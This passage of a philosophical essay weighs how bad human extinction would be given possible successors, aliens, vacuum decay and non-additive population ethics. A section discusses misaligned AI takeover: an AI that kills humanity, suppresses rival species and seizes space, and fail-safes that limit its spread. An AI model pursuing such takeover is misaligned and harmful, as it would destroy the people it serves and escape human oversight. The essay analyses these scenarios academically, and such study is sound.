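This order assumes that a successor would do good and that the welfare of wild animals can be left out. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* points out that someone who thinks most wild animals suffer, and expects this to continue, might prefer the end of all life on Earth to the end of humanity alone. For that person, the pathogen could be worse than the asteroid, because it would kill the only species able to reduce the suffering and leave the suffering animals alive.

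### A pathogen and an asteroid

*X-risks to all life v. to humans* (Harling 2020), a post that grew out of a conversation with Toby Ord, compares two disasters that might happen in the next century. The first, with a 1% chance, is an engineered pathogen that kills 99% of people but no other species. The second, with a 0.01% chance, is an asteroid 15 kilometres across that also kills 99% of people, along with every land vertebrate heavier than 25 kilograms. Harling assumes that humanity would die out in both cases, so someone who counts only human extinctions would worry about the pathogen 100 times as much as the asteroid.

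Now suppose that intelligence would never return in 70% of cases after the pathogen and in 95% of cases after the asteroid. The chance of losing intelligence on Earth for good is then

pathogen: 1% × 0.70 = 0.7%

asteroid: 0.01% × 0.95 = 0.0095%

If a successor would be as good as humanity, the stake is 70 for the pathogen and 95 for the asteroid. The pathogen's stake falls from 100% of the asteroid's to about 74%, so each percentage point of asteroid risk matters about a third more than one of pathogen risk.

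Harling made these numbers up to illustrate the method, and the size of the correction depends on how likely a successor is. With the earlier estimate of 46% for p after a catastrophe that spares other species, the stake for the pathogen is 54, and even an asteroid that left no chance of a successor would be less than twice as bad. If the chance of a successor after the pathogen were 90%, the asteroid could be ten times as bad.

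The correction also depends on what the successor would do, since whether one evolves matters less if it would achieve little. Harling suggested leaving this out of the comparison, because a successor would probably have much the same values whichever disaster came first. But if the successor would create only a tenth as much value as humanity, the two stakes become 97 and 99.5, and the ratio falls only from 100 to about 97.

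Harling also supposes that a successor might take a million years to evolve after the pathogen and 100 million after the asteroid. The delay itself would put few galaxies out of reach. It matters more if the successor might also destroy itself, because a slow recovery leaves less time for another attempt before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. Harling therefore proposes treating every catastrophe as a setback of a certain length and comparing that length with the roughly 600 million years he thinks remain. In such a model, a war that ruins a civilization and an impact that wipes out the large animals differ only in the length of the setback.

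### Whether the survivors would recover

The researcher Carl Shulman objected that neither of Harling's disasters was likely to end humanity. If 1% of people survived, there would be about 78 million of them, more than lived in the Roman Empire. They would know about crop rotation and better ploughs, and would inherit vast supplies. After a pandemic, the survivors would include people with some immunity. After an impact, people could live on stored food and learn to produce more without sunlight. Harling agreed that killing 99% of people would probably not cause extinction.

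This adds another factor to the calculation, the chance that the survivors fail to recover. Suppose they fail one time in ten after the pathogen and half the time after the asteroid, because its effects on the climate would make farming harder. The chance of losing intelligence for good becomes 0.07% for the pathogen and 0.00475% for the asteroid, and the ratio falls to about 15. With these numbers, human recovery matters much more to the comparison than the chance of a successor.

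Shulman also considers disasters that kill everyone. People are more adaptable than almost any other large animal, so an impact that killed all of them would have to be extremely severe, and few other complex species would survive it. A disease that killed only humans would leave chimpanzees in a good position to evolve as humans did, and Shulman thinks intelligence would be fairly likely to re-emerge. So if both disasters are certain to cause human extinction, the difference between them should be larger than Harling assumed. If intelligence failed to return in 30% of cases after the disease and in 99% after the impact, the original ratio of 100 would fall to about 30.

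Harling concludes that nuclear war and climate change may deserve more attention relative to engineered diseases. Shulman's comments support this only for versions of those disasters that could kill everyone, which are much less likely than less severe ones.

### If machines survive us

A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. If such a system killed everyone and kept running, it would have reasons to prevent any rival from developing, including an intelligent species of ape. Harling therefore assumes that an AI capable of destroying humanity would also destroy any equally intelligent species that evolved later. A reader added that if intelligence evolves easily, it may also be easy to build, so evidence that another species would replace us is also some evidence that dangerous AI will arrive soon.

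Unlike a pathogen or an asteroid, the AI might itself replace humanity by building a technological civilization and settling the reachable universe. The second premise of the argument from uniqueness, that no other intelligence will arise or arrive in the region humanity could have used, would then be false. Much could still be lost, because the third premise is only that intelligence is necessary for most of the value of the future, not that it is sufficient. A galaxy full of machines that felt nothing and cared about nothing worthwhile might be worth no more than an empty one.

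Proponents of the argument therefore have to specify whether extinction is bad because it ends intelligence or because it ends what intelligence can achieve. Anyone who values intelligence for its own sake should find some comfort in the machines. Anyone who values welfare needs to know whether the machines would have any, and how they would treat beings that do. Intelligence as defined here includes the capacity to act for moral reasons, which rules out some machines but leaves open how good the others would be. If the machines carried on humanity's projects, they would count as its descendants, and the death of the last human would not be human extinction in the sense used here.

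Not every AI catastrophe would involve extinction, either. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilization and from a permanent loss of human influence. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that even if people survived a takeover, the future would probably be much less good. In the formula, survivors with no control over space reduce the long-term loss only slightly, however much their survival matters to them.

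Calling the event an existential catastrophe does not settle how bad it would be either. Ord defines the term by the potential of humanity or its descendants. *Are existential risks just about humanity* supports keeping this definition but accepts the strange consequence that an existential catastrophe might not be bad at all if other moral agents used our part of the universe well.

People often assume that an uncontrolled AI would create nothing of value. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* traces much of this belief to the stereotype of a machine that turns everything into paperclips, and cites a Twitter poll in support. The poll is evidence about why people hold the belief, which may still be true. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* gives a more direct reason for doubt. Developers might give a system many of the values they wanted but fail to make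 it unwilling to seize power. It could then take over and still do some good. Forethought leans towards thinking this would be less bad than takeover by a person, since people who seize power are more likely than most to be cruel or vengeful. But this comparison does not show that AI would do as well as a humanity that nobody had taken over.

### Animals, aliens and machines as heirs

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, consider all three possible successors together. They say some animals would probably survive most of the ways humanity could die out, with exceptions including misaligned AI, some forms of nanotechnology and some cosmic disasters. The surviving animals might eventually evolve into a civilization, and civilizations from other planets might also settle the space that humans would have settled. Brauner and Grosse-Holz would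 prefer humans to either, because they think humans are more likely to share our considered values. Several readers of a draft disagreed and expected their own considered values not to depend on anything specific to humans.

If Brauner and Grosse-Holz are right, the possibility of heirs affects optimists and pessimists differently. For an optimist, who thinks humanity's future would be good, an heir could make extinction less bad or worse, depending on whether the heir's future would also be good. A pessimist should expect the heir to be even worse than humanity, and so has a reason to want humanity to survive that they would not have if extinction left the universe empty.

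Their model makes this precise. Let V be the good that humanity would create in space and D the bad, so that H = V − D. An heir's ratio of good to bad is r times humanity's, and its total of good and bad together is a times humanity's, with r and a both between 0 and 1. An heir appears with probability p. The expected value of extinction is then

p × a × (V + D) × (rV/D − 1) / (rV/D + 1)

An example with p = 0.5, r = 0.5 and a = 1 shows how this works:

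| | Good (V) | Bad (D) | Value of humanity's future | Expected value of an heir | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 80 | 20 | 60 | 17 | 43 |
| Pessimist | 40 | 60 | −20 | −25 | 5 |

The pessimist still thinks humanity's future would be bad but should now mildly prefer it to extinction. The optimist should care somewhat less about extinction than before. Someone who finds the two views equally plausible should now put the stake at about 24, up from 20 without heirs. Brauner and Grosse-Holz likewise conclude that people who are unsure should become slightly more favourable to preventing extinction.

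The result for the pessimist depends heavily on a. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that an heir's values might be so unrelated to ours that we would see its civilization as nearly neutral. If a were 0.2, the heir's expected value would be −5 and the stake would be −15, so the pessimist would still see humanity's survival as a loss.

They expect an uncontrolled AI to settle space and worry that it would create many digital minds as tools without caring how those minds felt. That would give even pessimists a reason to prevent it. But they also count some futures run by an uncontrolled AI as part of humanity's own future, because people would have built the machines. Anyone using their estimates must avoid counting the same AI both as a danger humanity faces if it survives and as humanity's successor.

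### Three times as bad

Finnveden's simulations suggest that if humanity went extinct and left other civilizations free to take its place, they would eventually settle about 70% of humanity's share, and 30% would stay empty. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum used these rounded figures to estimate that preventing a misaligned AI from taking over is about three times as good as preventing this kind of extinction.

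His unrounded figure was 64%, so if the whole reachable universe is worth 100 and our share is worth 5, the loss from plain extinction is 36% of 5, or 1.8. If an AI took our share, kept everyone else out and created nothing of value, the loss would be the full 5. That is about 2.8 times as large (5/1.8), or about 3.3 times with the rounded figures (1/0.3). Humanity's small share of space does not affect this ratio, since it reduces both losses by the same factor.

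This calculation rests on three main assumptions: the AI's future is worth nothing, aliens would do as well as we would, and whoever reaches a region first keeps it. The table shows the results of changing these assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption changed | Loss from the AI | Loss from plain extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| The AI does half as well as we would | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
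| The AI's future is as bad as ours is good | 10 | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| Aliens do half as well as we would | 5 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| Aliens create nothing of value | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Aliens' use of our share is as bad as ours is good | 5 | 8.2 | 0.6 |
| Aliens take back half of what they would have settled | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| The AI also seizes an equal amount of space from others | 10 | 1.8 | 5.6 |

An AI that did 64% as well as humanity would be no worse than plain extinction, because the neighbours would have created the same amount of value in our absence. If the neighbours would do harm, a worthless AI is better than plain extinction because it keeps them out. If humanity is alone and no successor will evolve, a worthless AI and plain extinction both mean a loss of 100, so the ratio is 1.

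Another problem with the second assumption is that aliens may lose control of their machines too, and some of the expanding civilizations in Finnveden's simulations could be the result. If a fifth of the space they would take from us went to machines that created nothing, the loss from plain extinction would be about 2.4 and the ratio would fall to about 2. To keep the original ratio, we have to assume that aliens handle AI well while considering a case in which we do not.

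The estimate also leaves out successors on Earth. If there were a 90% chance that an equally good species would evolve here and claim the space that neighbours would have left empty, the loss from plain extinction would be only 0.18. The loss from the AI would still be 5, about 28 times as much. A different estimate on the Forum reaches a ratio of about three, mainly by counting successors on Earth. It assumes that another species would certainly evolve within half a billion years and would do 70% as well as we would. Plain extinction would then lose 30% of the value, while a catastrophe that prevents all successors would lose 100%. The agreement between the two estimates is weak evidence for the ratio, because they rely on different guesses and either could easily have given another number.

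Not every AI disaster would stop other civilizations from settling our share. An AI might kill everyone and then break down, or never leave the Earth. If half of the AI catastrophes that killed everyone were like this, the average loss across all of them would be 3.4 and the ratio would be 1.9.

This gives some value to fail-safes that would stop a machine from spreading even after people had lost control of it. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* distinguishes between making it more likely that AI is aligned and making it more likely that AI is aligned if Earth produces a civilization that spreads through space. A successful fail-safe would do only the second. On Finnveden's figures, it would reduce the loss from 5 to 1.8, nearly two thirds of the benefit of preventing the catastrophe, but it would not help the people the machine had killed.

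### A catastrophe that spreads at the speed of light

Around 2000, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in New York, prompted fears that an experiment might destroy the Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, list three ways this might happen. A collision could produce a small black hole that swallowed the planet, or a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Neither would probably affect the rest of the Galaxy. The third, worse possibility is that empty space is not in its lowest possible energy state, and that a strong enough disturbance could tip a small region into a lower one. The change would then spread outwards at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.

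This last event is called vacuum decay, and it would destroy nearly as much value in a crowded universe as in an empty one. If humanity is alone, the loss is 100. If there are other civilizations as good as ours, the loss is our 5 and most of the 95 that they would have created, although the most distant ones would have billions of years before the decay reached them. Earlier calculations left out other civilizations because our fate did not affect them, but here it does. On the same figures, the loss would be 1.8 from plain extinction and 5 from a worthless AI, so vacuum decay would be up to about 55 times as bad as extinction and 20 times as bad as the AI.

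It is also extremely unlikely. The main reassurance is that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time, and we are still here. But our own survival is weak evidence because of the observation selection effect. Tegmark and Bostrom avoid this problem for black holes and strangelets by pointing out that every planet from Mercury to Neptune has lasted 4.6 billion years without collapsing. This argument would not work for vacuum decay, which travels at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming.

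They used the Earth's age to put an upper limit on the risk of vacuum decay. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, fairly late for a habitable planet. If disasters often sterilized whole regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier, before a disaster had reached their region. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that such disasters strike any given place less than about once in a billion years. The Brookhaven safety report suggested that natural collisions were at least a thousand times as likely as accelerators to cause such a disaster, so they put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² per year. The limit does not apply to nuclear war, engineered diseases or other dangers that only technology makes possible.

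The physicist Adrian Kent, in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, found an error in this argument. If disasters can strike a planet only once it exists, a planet that formed early is as likely as one that formed late to survive long enough to produce observers. The Earth's late formation is then no evidence of how common disasters are. This objection is strong for asteroids, black holes and most of the other dangers on the list, but much weaker for vacuum decay, which would prevent planets from forming later in any region it had crossed.

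Kent also disputes the factor of a thousand. He writes that, on more cautious assumptions, the safety report supports a factor of only ten, which would raise the limit to 10⁻¹⁰ per year. A limit this low is only as reliable as the reasoning behind it. *Probing the Improbable (2008)* points out that the collider had already operated for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the safety case ignored the selection effect.

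They called a risk of 10⁻¹² per year "reassuringly small", but Kent disagreed because the loss would include all future generations. If we count only the eight billion people alive now, the risk amounts to less than one expected death per century. If the reachable universe could support 10³⁵ lives, the expected loss is about 10²³ lives per year. For vacuum decay, that figure would be much the same whether those lives were human or alien.

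## If others exist but can never be reached

Even vacuum decay would never reach most of the universe. Anyone living in those regions can never settle our galaxies, and nothing we do can help or harm them. On the total view, their existence therefore doesn't change how bad human extinction would be.

The total view counts each life separately, so beings we can never reach don't affect the value of a human future. On some other views, that value depends on how many beings live elsewhere and how well their lives go, even if we can never reach them. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) work out how much difference this makes.

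### Adding and averaging

A view is additive if the value of an outcome is a sum with one term for each being, and each term depends only on that being's own welfare. On the total view, the term is the being's welfare. On a critical-level view, it is welfare minus a fixed amount c, so an extra life improves the outcome only if its welfare is above c.

The average view is not additive, since it holds that an outcome is as good as the average welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. Variable-value views fall between the total and average views. The simplest version multiplies average welfare by a number that rises with population size but eventually levels off. Extra people count for almost as much as on the total view when the population is small, but in a huge population they matter mainly through their effect on the average.

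Suppose that 10¹⁰ people exist, each with a welfare of 1. We can raise them all to 2, or leave them as they are and create 10¹³ more people with a welfare of 1.5. If nobody else ever lives, the average is 2 in the first case and just under 1.5 in the second, so the first is better on the average view. Creating 10³⁰ people instead of 10¹³ would not change this, because the average would still be below 1.5. On the total view, creating the new people is about 1,500 times as good as raising the welfare of existing people.

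The table shows the average welfare of everyone, including a background population of beings whose existence and welfare our choice does not affect.

| Background population | Change nothing | Raise existing people to 2 | Create 10¹³ people at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 1.4995 |
| 10¹⁵ beings at 0 | 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 0.01486 |
| 10¹⁵ beings at 3 | 2.99998 | 2.99999 | 2.98513 |

If the background is at 0, creating the people raises the average nearly 1,500 times as much as improving existing lives does, which is almost exactly the ratio on the total view. If the background is at 3, creating them makes things worse, even though their lives are good and they harm nobody.

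The first theorem in the paper explains this pattern. For any population X, let S(X) be the sum of each member's welfare minus c, where c is the average welfare of the background population Z. Writing |X| for the number of beings in X, the average welfare of X and Z together is

c + S(X) / (|X| + |Z|)

If we compare X with another possible population Y, and Z is far larger than both, the two denominators are almost the same, so the outcome with the larger S has the higher average. With a large enough background, the average view therefore ranks outcomes in the same way as a critical-level view whose critical level is the background's average welfare.

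If S(X) is greater than S(Y), the background is large enough when

|Z| > (|X| S(Y) − |Y| S(X)) / (S(X) − S(Y))

In the example, with c at 0, creating the new people becomes the better option once there are about 3.3 billion background beings. The two options are almost equally good at that size, but the gap widens as the background grows. With 10¹³ background beings, creating the people is about 750 times as good as improving existing lives, and the ratio approaches 1,500 as the background grows further. Tarsney and Thomas prove this kind of agreement for relative sizes as well as rankings, which matters because real choices usually change only the probability of extinction.

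Concern for equality can also make distant beings relevant, since a new person may be better or worse off than they are. Tarsney and Thomas show that when the background population is large, many egalitarian views approach additive views that give extra weight to the worse off. One exception is a view that ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each person a weight that shrinks geometrically with their rank. With a large enough background population, this view implies that a tiny benefit to one person can outweigh an enormous benefit to someone slightly better off.

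### When being alone makes survival matter less

The 10¹³ extra people in the example could be the future generations who live if humanity survives. In an otherwise empty universe, their existence raises average welfare by about 0.5, while increasing present people's welfare to 2 raises the average by 1. Securing the future is therefore about half as good as helping the present generation. If there are also 10¹⁵ distant beings at welfare 0, securing the future is nearly 1,500 times as good.

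On the average view, being alone can make survival less important, whereas Parfit claims that being alone makes it matter even more. When few other beings ever live, present people are a large share of the population, so improving their lives raises the average a lot. Most of the possible gain from a larger population comes early, because the average can never rise above the welfare of the people added.

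This reversal requires the distant beings to be worse off than future people would be. If both groups had a welfare of 1.5, a large number of distant beings would make adding those future people almost neutral. If the distant beings were at 3, our survival would be bad on the average view, but we would not have this reason to regret it if we were alone. Someone who accepts the average view therefore needs to know how well distant beings live before deciding whether their existence makes our survival more or less important.

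If the lives elsewhere are miserable, with an average welfare of −1, then adding human lives at −0.5 raises the overall average, even though those human lives are not worth living. Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that someone sympathetic to average or variable-value views could therefore regard human survival as desirable even if future lives were bad on the whole.

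Most philosophers who study these questions find it very implausible that creating miserable lives could make things better. Other people's intuitions are less consistent. In a study that Mogensen describes, non-philosophers tended to approve of adding miserable people in concrete examples if this raised average wellbeing. When asked about the idea in the abstract, they were mildly against it, averaging 3.31 on a scale where 4 was neutral.

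The sign of c depends partly on what kind of life is most common. If small animals make up most of the background, its average welfare is probably close to zero, and perhaps negative, because most of them die young. If members of advanced civilizations make up most of it, the average could be very high or very low. In the 2022 version of *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas show how easily these members could outnumber animals. If a typical living planet produces 10²³ wild animals over its lifetime, and one living planet in a million produces a civilization with 10³⁵ members, then civilizations average 10²⁹ members per living planet, a million times the number of wild animals.

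The average welfare of life on Earth so far may be a poor guide to the average welfare of life elsewhere. Mogensen points out that a fair comparison would include the Earth's future, which may be far larger than its past and very different from it. The Earth may also be atypical. By the estimates he cites, the observable universe has about 10²⁰ Earth-like planets, and we have found no life on any of the others.

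### The animals that lived before us

If humanity is the only intelligent species that ever exists, the background population is still not empty. About 10¹¹ humans have lived so far, compared with fewer than 10¹⁰ alive today, and other animals have been far more numerous. Tarsney and Thomas estimate the number of past mammals by assuming that at least 10¹¹ wild mammals have been alive at any time since the extinction of the dinosaurs, and that a tenth of them died each year:

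10¹¹ × 0.1 × 66 million = 6.6 × 10¹⁷

They regard this as very conservative, because most wild mammals live for much less than ten years. The same method gives at least 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates over the last 500 million years, most of them fish. Insects and other invertebrates would raise the number if they have any welfare.

Beings elsewhere would probably add far more to the background than to the part of the universe we can affect. By the paper's figures, we could reach about 20 billion of the roughly 400 billion galaxies we can observe. The whole universe appears to be at least 7.7 times as large as the observable part, and therefore at least 154 times as large as the part we could reach. If life arises independently in many places, more than 99% of it should be beyond our reach.

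To see what these numbers imply, Tarsney and Thomas imagine a 50% chance of a catastrophe that would prevent a future of 10¹⁷ people, about as many as the Earth could support at ten billion per century for a billion years. Present people have a welfare of 1, and future people would have 2. They ask how much of its welfare the present generation should be willing to give up for a small reduction in risk, judging each option by its expected average welfare.

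The table gives the reduction that would justify giving up 1% of present welfare. The rows for past humans and for mammals at full weight extend the paper's calculation. Past humans have a welfare of 1 here, and the other background populations have an average welfare of 0.

| Background population | Reduction in risk that would justify giving up 1% |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 200 |
| 10¹¹ past humans | 1 in 2,200 |
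| 10¹³, roughly past mammals weighted by brain and lifespan | 1 in 400,000 |
| 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past mammals at full weight | 1 in 1.9 billion |
| 10²⁰ beings | 1 in 2 billion |

An additive view with a critical level of 0 also gives 1 in 2 billion. So if humanity stays on Earth and past mammals count fully, someone who holds the average view should care about survival almost as much as someone who holds the total view. Distant civilizations at welfare 0 would hardly change this.

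Unreachable civilizations could greatly change the value of averting extinction if humanity would otherwise settle space. With a future of 10³⁵ lives and only past mammals in the background, a reduction in risk of 1 in 26 billion justifies the same sacrifice on the average view. That is much smaller than 1 in 200, but the additive view requires a reduction of only 1 in 2 × 10²⁷. The average view comes close to the additive figure only if the background population is much larger than the 10³⁵ people whose existence is at stake, and there have been too few animals on Earth for that. Being alone could therefore make survival nearly 10¹⁷ times less important on the average view, provided that the missing civilizations would have had an average welfare near 0.

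### Whether to leave the background out

Many people will find it absurd to let our decisions depend on fish that died 400 million years ago. Someone who holds the average view could try to avoid this by counting only beings in our causal future, the part of space and time that our actions can affect. The average would then exclude past animals and unreachable civilizations, so whether such civilizations exist would make no difference.

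Tarsney and Thomas reply that it is hard to see why anyone should improve the average in their own part of the universe if doing so makes the whole universe worse. They also show that the restriction can set people with identical values against each other. In their example, Ann must create either a person with a welfare of 0, who would die before Ben makes his own choice, or a person with a welfare of −1, who would live alongside whoever Ben creates. Ben will then create either three people at 5 or one at 6.

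If Ann chooses the person at 0, Ben will ignore that person, who will be in the past by then, and create the single person at 6. The average from Ann's standpoint will be 3. If she chooses the person at −1, Ben will count that person and create the three people at 5, because his group will then average 3.5 instead of 2.5. Ann therefore creates the unhappy person to influence Ben. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5, which would have averaged 3.75 from Ann's standpoint and 5 from Ben's.

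The restriction may not even remove most of the background. At least 10¹² wild mammals will probably live about equally well over the next century whatever we choose. Our choices may change which animals are born, but the size of the background depends only on how many beings are certain to exist at each level of welfare, not on who they are. The same applies to most humans when the choice is small, such as whether to spend a million dollars on malaria nets or on reducing the risk of extinction. This argument is less convincing for a choice that could decide whether humanity has a future.

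Another way to shrink the background is to give simple animals less weight. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has suggested, as an illustration, that a mouse might count for a fiftieth as much as a person. This only reduces the weighted total of past mammals to about 10¹⁶. Weighting by neurons has a larger effect, because humans have roughly 2,875 times as many neurons in the cortex as mice. Weighting by both neurons and lifespan reduces the total to about 10¹³, which is still a thousand times the present human population.

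Tarsney and Thomas add that any such weighting conflicts with the ideal of giving every being equal consideration. Someone could still choose weights low enough to make past animals irrelevant. If only humans count, the sacrifice in the table is worth making only if it reduces the risk by at least about 1 in 2,200. Survival is then much less important than on an additive view, but still about ten times as important as with no background population.

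### Ancient Egyptians and distant galaxies

Critics of the average view usually reject it because it makes distant people relevant at all. In *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, Sider (1991) describes a case in which someone creates a hermit whose life is worth living and who never affects anyone else. On the average view, this is wrong if enough ancient Egyptians lived better lives than the hermit, and right if enough of them were miserable. This implies that archaeological evidence could settle whether creating the hermit was wrong, which is hard to believe.

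People often accept the average view to avoid what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. On the total view, for any population of people with excellent lives, there is a better, much larger one in which everyone's life is barely worth living. The average view avoids this when nobody else exists. But with 10¹⁵ background beings at welfare 0, adding 10¹³ people at welfare 1 is better than adding 10¹⁰ people at welfare 100, because it raises the average about ten times as much.

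Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, find a similar problem for variable-value views without relying on animals or aliens. They assume that humanity will have a long and prosperous future, and that adding a typical professor from a rich country would not make the world worse. To satisfy the second assumption, a variable-value view has to give considerable weight to the number of people. It then also implies, in many particular cases, that a huge population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

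Distant beings could also exploit someone who holds the average view. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that we hold it and that the inhabitants of the Andromeda galaxy, who can send us messages but cannot visit, hold the total view. The Andromedans could create an enormous number of small animals with bland lives and send us proof. The average welfare of our background population would then be close to zero, and we would start acting much as they wanted. We could not manipulate them in the same way, because on the total view what happens in our galaxy does not affect the value of what they do in theirs.

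The authors do not regard this as a strong reason to reject the average view, and the trick might fail in practice because a background that was already large would be hard to change. Still, the example shows why the view is odd. It implies that a message about creatures we could never meet might give us a reason to save humanity, even if it contained nothing about the dangers we faced or our descendants' lives.

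### If value levels off

Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, holds that adding people is more valuable when few exist than when many do. Grill (2015) describes the article as a rare attempt to explain how humanity's survival could be valuable within a general theory of value, and says it begins with the importance that Aquinas, Leibniz and Kant seem to have placed on preserving animal species. As Sider explains the analogy, we go to great lengths to save the last few members of an endangered species, and perhaps people are also more valuable when there are fewer of them.

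Hurka's view avoids one implausible result of the average view. Suppose Adam and Eve, each with a welfare of 100, could create a hundred people at 99. The average would fall slightly, so on the average view they should not create them. On Hurka's view, a hundred good lives are well worth adding when only two people exist. But Hudson (1987), in *The Diminishing Marginal Value of Happy People*, argues that such a compromise has the same faults as the average view once the population is large. On Hurka's version, whether to create the hermit still depends on the ancient Egyptians.

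Tarsney and Thomas prove that variable-value views also approach a critical-level view as the background population grows. They cannot say how large that population has to be, because value could level off at ten billion people or at 10⁵⁰. It is also unclear from the endangered-species analogy which beings to count. An alien civilization makes us less rare if we count all intelligent beings, but not if we count only humans. If we count mice too, humanity was never close to being alone.

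A simpler version of the idea puts an upper limit on the value of the universe. Suppose that this value is

100 × T / (T + 10¹²)

where T is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives. The table compares improving present lives, which adds 10¹⁰ units of welfare, with securing a long future, which adds 10¹⁷. For simplicity, the first row starts from a universe with no welfare in it.

| Welfare elsewhere | Value of improving present lives | Value of a long future | Ratio |
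|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 99.999 | about 100 |
| 10²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | about 10 million |

The third column of the table supports Parfit's claim, since a long future is worth about 10¹¹ times as much if nobody lives elsewhere. The last column supports the opposite claim, since the importance of securing a long future, relative to helping people now, is about 100,000 times greater if the universe already contains a great deal of welfare than if nobody lives elsewhere.

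If someone holds only this view and has to choose between the two projects, only the ratio of their values matters. But most people also care about things whose value does not shrink as the universe's population grows, such as keeping promises or looking after their own children. In a crowded universe, a long human future may count for almost nothing compared with these, though it is still millions of times as good as a small improvement to present lives. The same distinction applies to the average view, on which a larger background population shrinks the effect of everything we do.

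*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) explains why people want a limit of this kind. Without one, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future spread across billions of galaxies, with extinction otherwise, can be better than a guaranteed wonderful society of a hundred billion people in our solar system. But Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a limit on the value of the whole universe would make little practical difference. If vast numbers of civilizations exist elsewhere, humanity can change the total only slightly, and over such a small range value rises almost in a straight line. Doubling the size of our future would still nearly double its value, so the gamble would still look better.

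A limit on the value that humanity itself adds would avoid this, because the existence of others would not affect how close we were to the limit. A good society around one star might then achieve most of what was possible. But such views can favour an option that is worse for the universe as a whole. Suppose the value of what others do is equally likely to be 0 or 10. One option adds 5 either way, for a total of 5 or 15. Another adds 15.5 if their value is 0 and subtracts 4.5 if it is 10, for a total of 15.5 or 5.5. The second option is better for the universe, because it gives equal chances of 5.5 and 15.5 rather than 5 and 15. If we count any contribution above 10 as only 10, however, the second option is worth 2.75 on average and the first, worth 5, looks better.

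Moorhouse and MacAskill also note that results depend on how one combines good and bad. If the two cancel out before the limit applies, a million galaxies of good things, a million of equally bad things and one happy society around a single star can add up to a mostly great future. They count this against views that let good and bad cancel. They find it more natural to count the two separately, with the limit applied to good things alone. One star system's worth of bad things could then cancel more than half of the greatest value possible, which they take to show that a mostly great future would have to be almost free of bad things.

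### An infinite universe

All of this assumes that the number of beings is finite, but the universe may be infinite and contain infinitely many of them. If good lives elsewhere add up to an infinite total, the total is infinite whether or not humanity survives, and the difference between the two totals is undefined. A common fix is to compare the two outcomes person by person and add up the differences, counting anyone who does not exist in an outcome as having a welfare of 0 in it. The stake is then still H − pR, as long as our choice affects only finitely many beings.

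The average view has to be modified differently, because an infinite population has no ordinary average. One could take the average within a region, let the region grow, and see whether the average approaches the same number wherever one starts. If it does, a finite humanity cannot change that number. Tarsney and Thomas suggest that someone who holds the average view should then use the critical-level view, with c set to that number. With an infinite background, the two views would agree exactly about which finite changes were improvements.

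If the universe is infinite and matter is arranged at random, every finite arrangement should recur, including the Earth and everyone on it. Those copies could not use the galaxies we left empty, so they would not replace us in the way that matters for what is at stake. They also would not make death less bad for the people here. But humanity would still exist elsewhere after going extinct on Earth, which undermines the idea that we are valuable because nothing else like us exists.

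Exact copies of us might also change how we should choose. If we neglect an asteroid because one planet is a negligible part of the universe, our copies will reason the same way and neglect theirs. Some decision theorists hold that we should choose as if we were deciding for all of them. On that approach, the background would include only beings whose lives do not depend on how people like us decide, such as most wild animals. It would exclude our copies, because their fate depends on the same reasoning as ours.

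## If a replacement would be just as good

Suppose humanity dies out and another civilization takes its place. The newcomers may have evolved on Earth or come from another star, but they are as happy, wise and numerous as our descendants would have been. Nobody knows whether a real successor would do so well, but assuming it would lets us ask whether we would lose anything through extinction that a replacement could not supply.

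On the total view, the loss from extinction would be the lives of the people who die and whatever good humanity would have done before the newcomers arrived. Apart from that delay, p is 1 and R equals H, so the stake is zero. Mogensen observes that if humanity survives, billions of people will still die, many of them horribly, and that the key difference seems to be that others will survive them. In the test case, others do survive them, so the question is whether it matters that those others are not human.

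Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sorts the main positions into equivalence views, further-loss views and pro-extinctionist views. On an equivalence view, extinction is only as bad as the way it happens. On a further-loss view, it also destroys something, and on a pro-extinctionist view, it would be better if humanity no longer existed. People who hold further-loss views disagree about the test case, because newcomers can supply the happiness of future generations but perhaps not everything else that people think extinction would destroy.

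### Attachment

In *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) asks his audience to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He predicts that most people would be deeply dismayed and would lose interest in much of what they now do. Someone looking for a cure for cancer, for example, might see little point in continuing, because the cure may be decades away and most of its value lies in the people it would help over a long period. Scheffler thinks few people would dismiss the news because they would not be there to see it, or add up all the joy and cruelty that would end to decide whether the news was good or bad. He concludes that in one specific sense the survival of humanity matters more to us than our own survival, in a passage that Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* reproduces.

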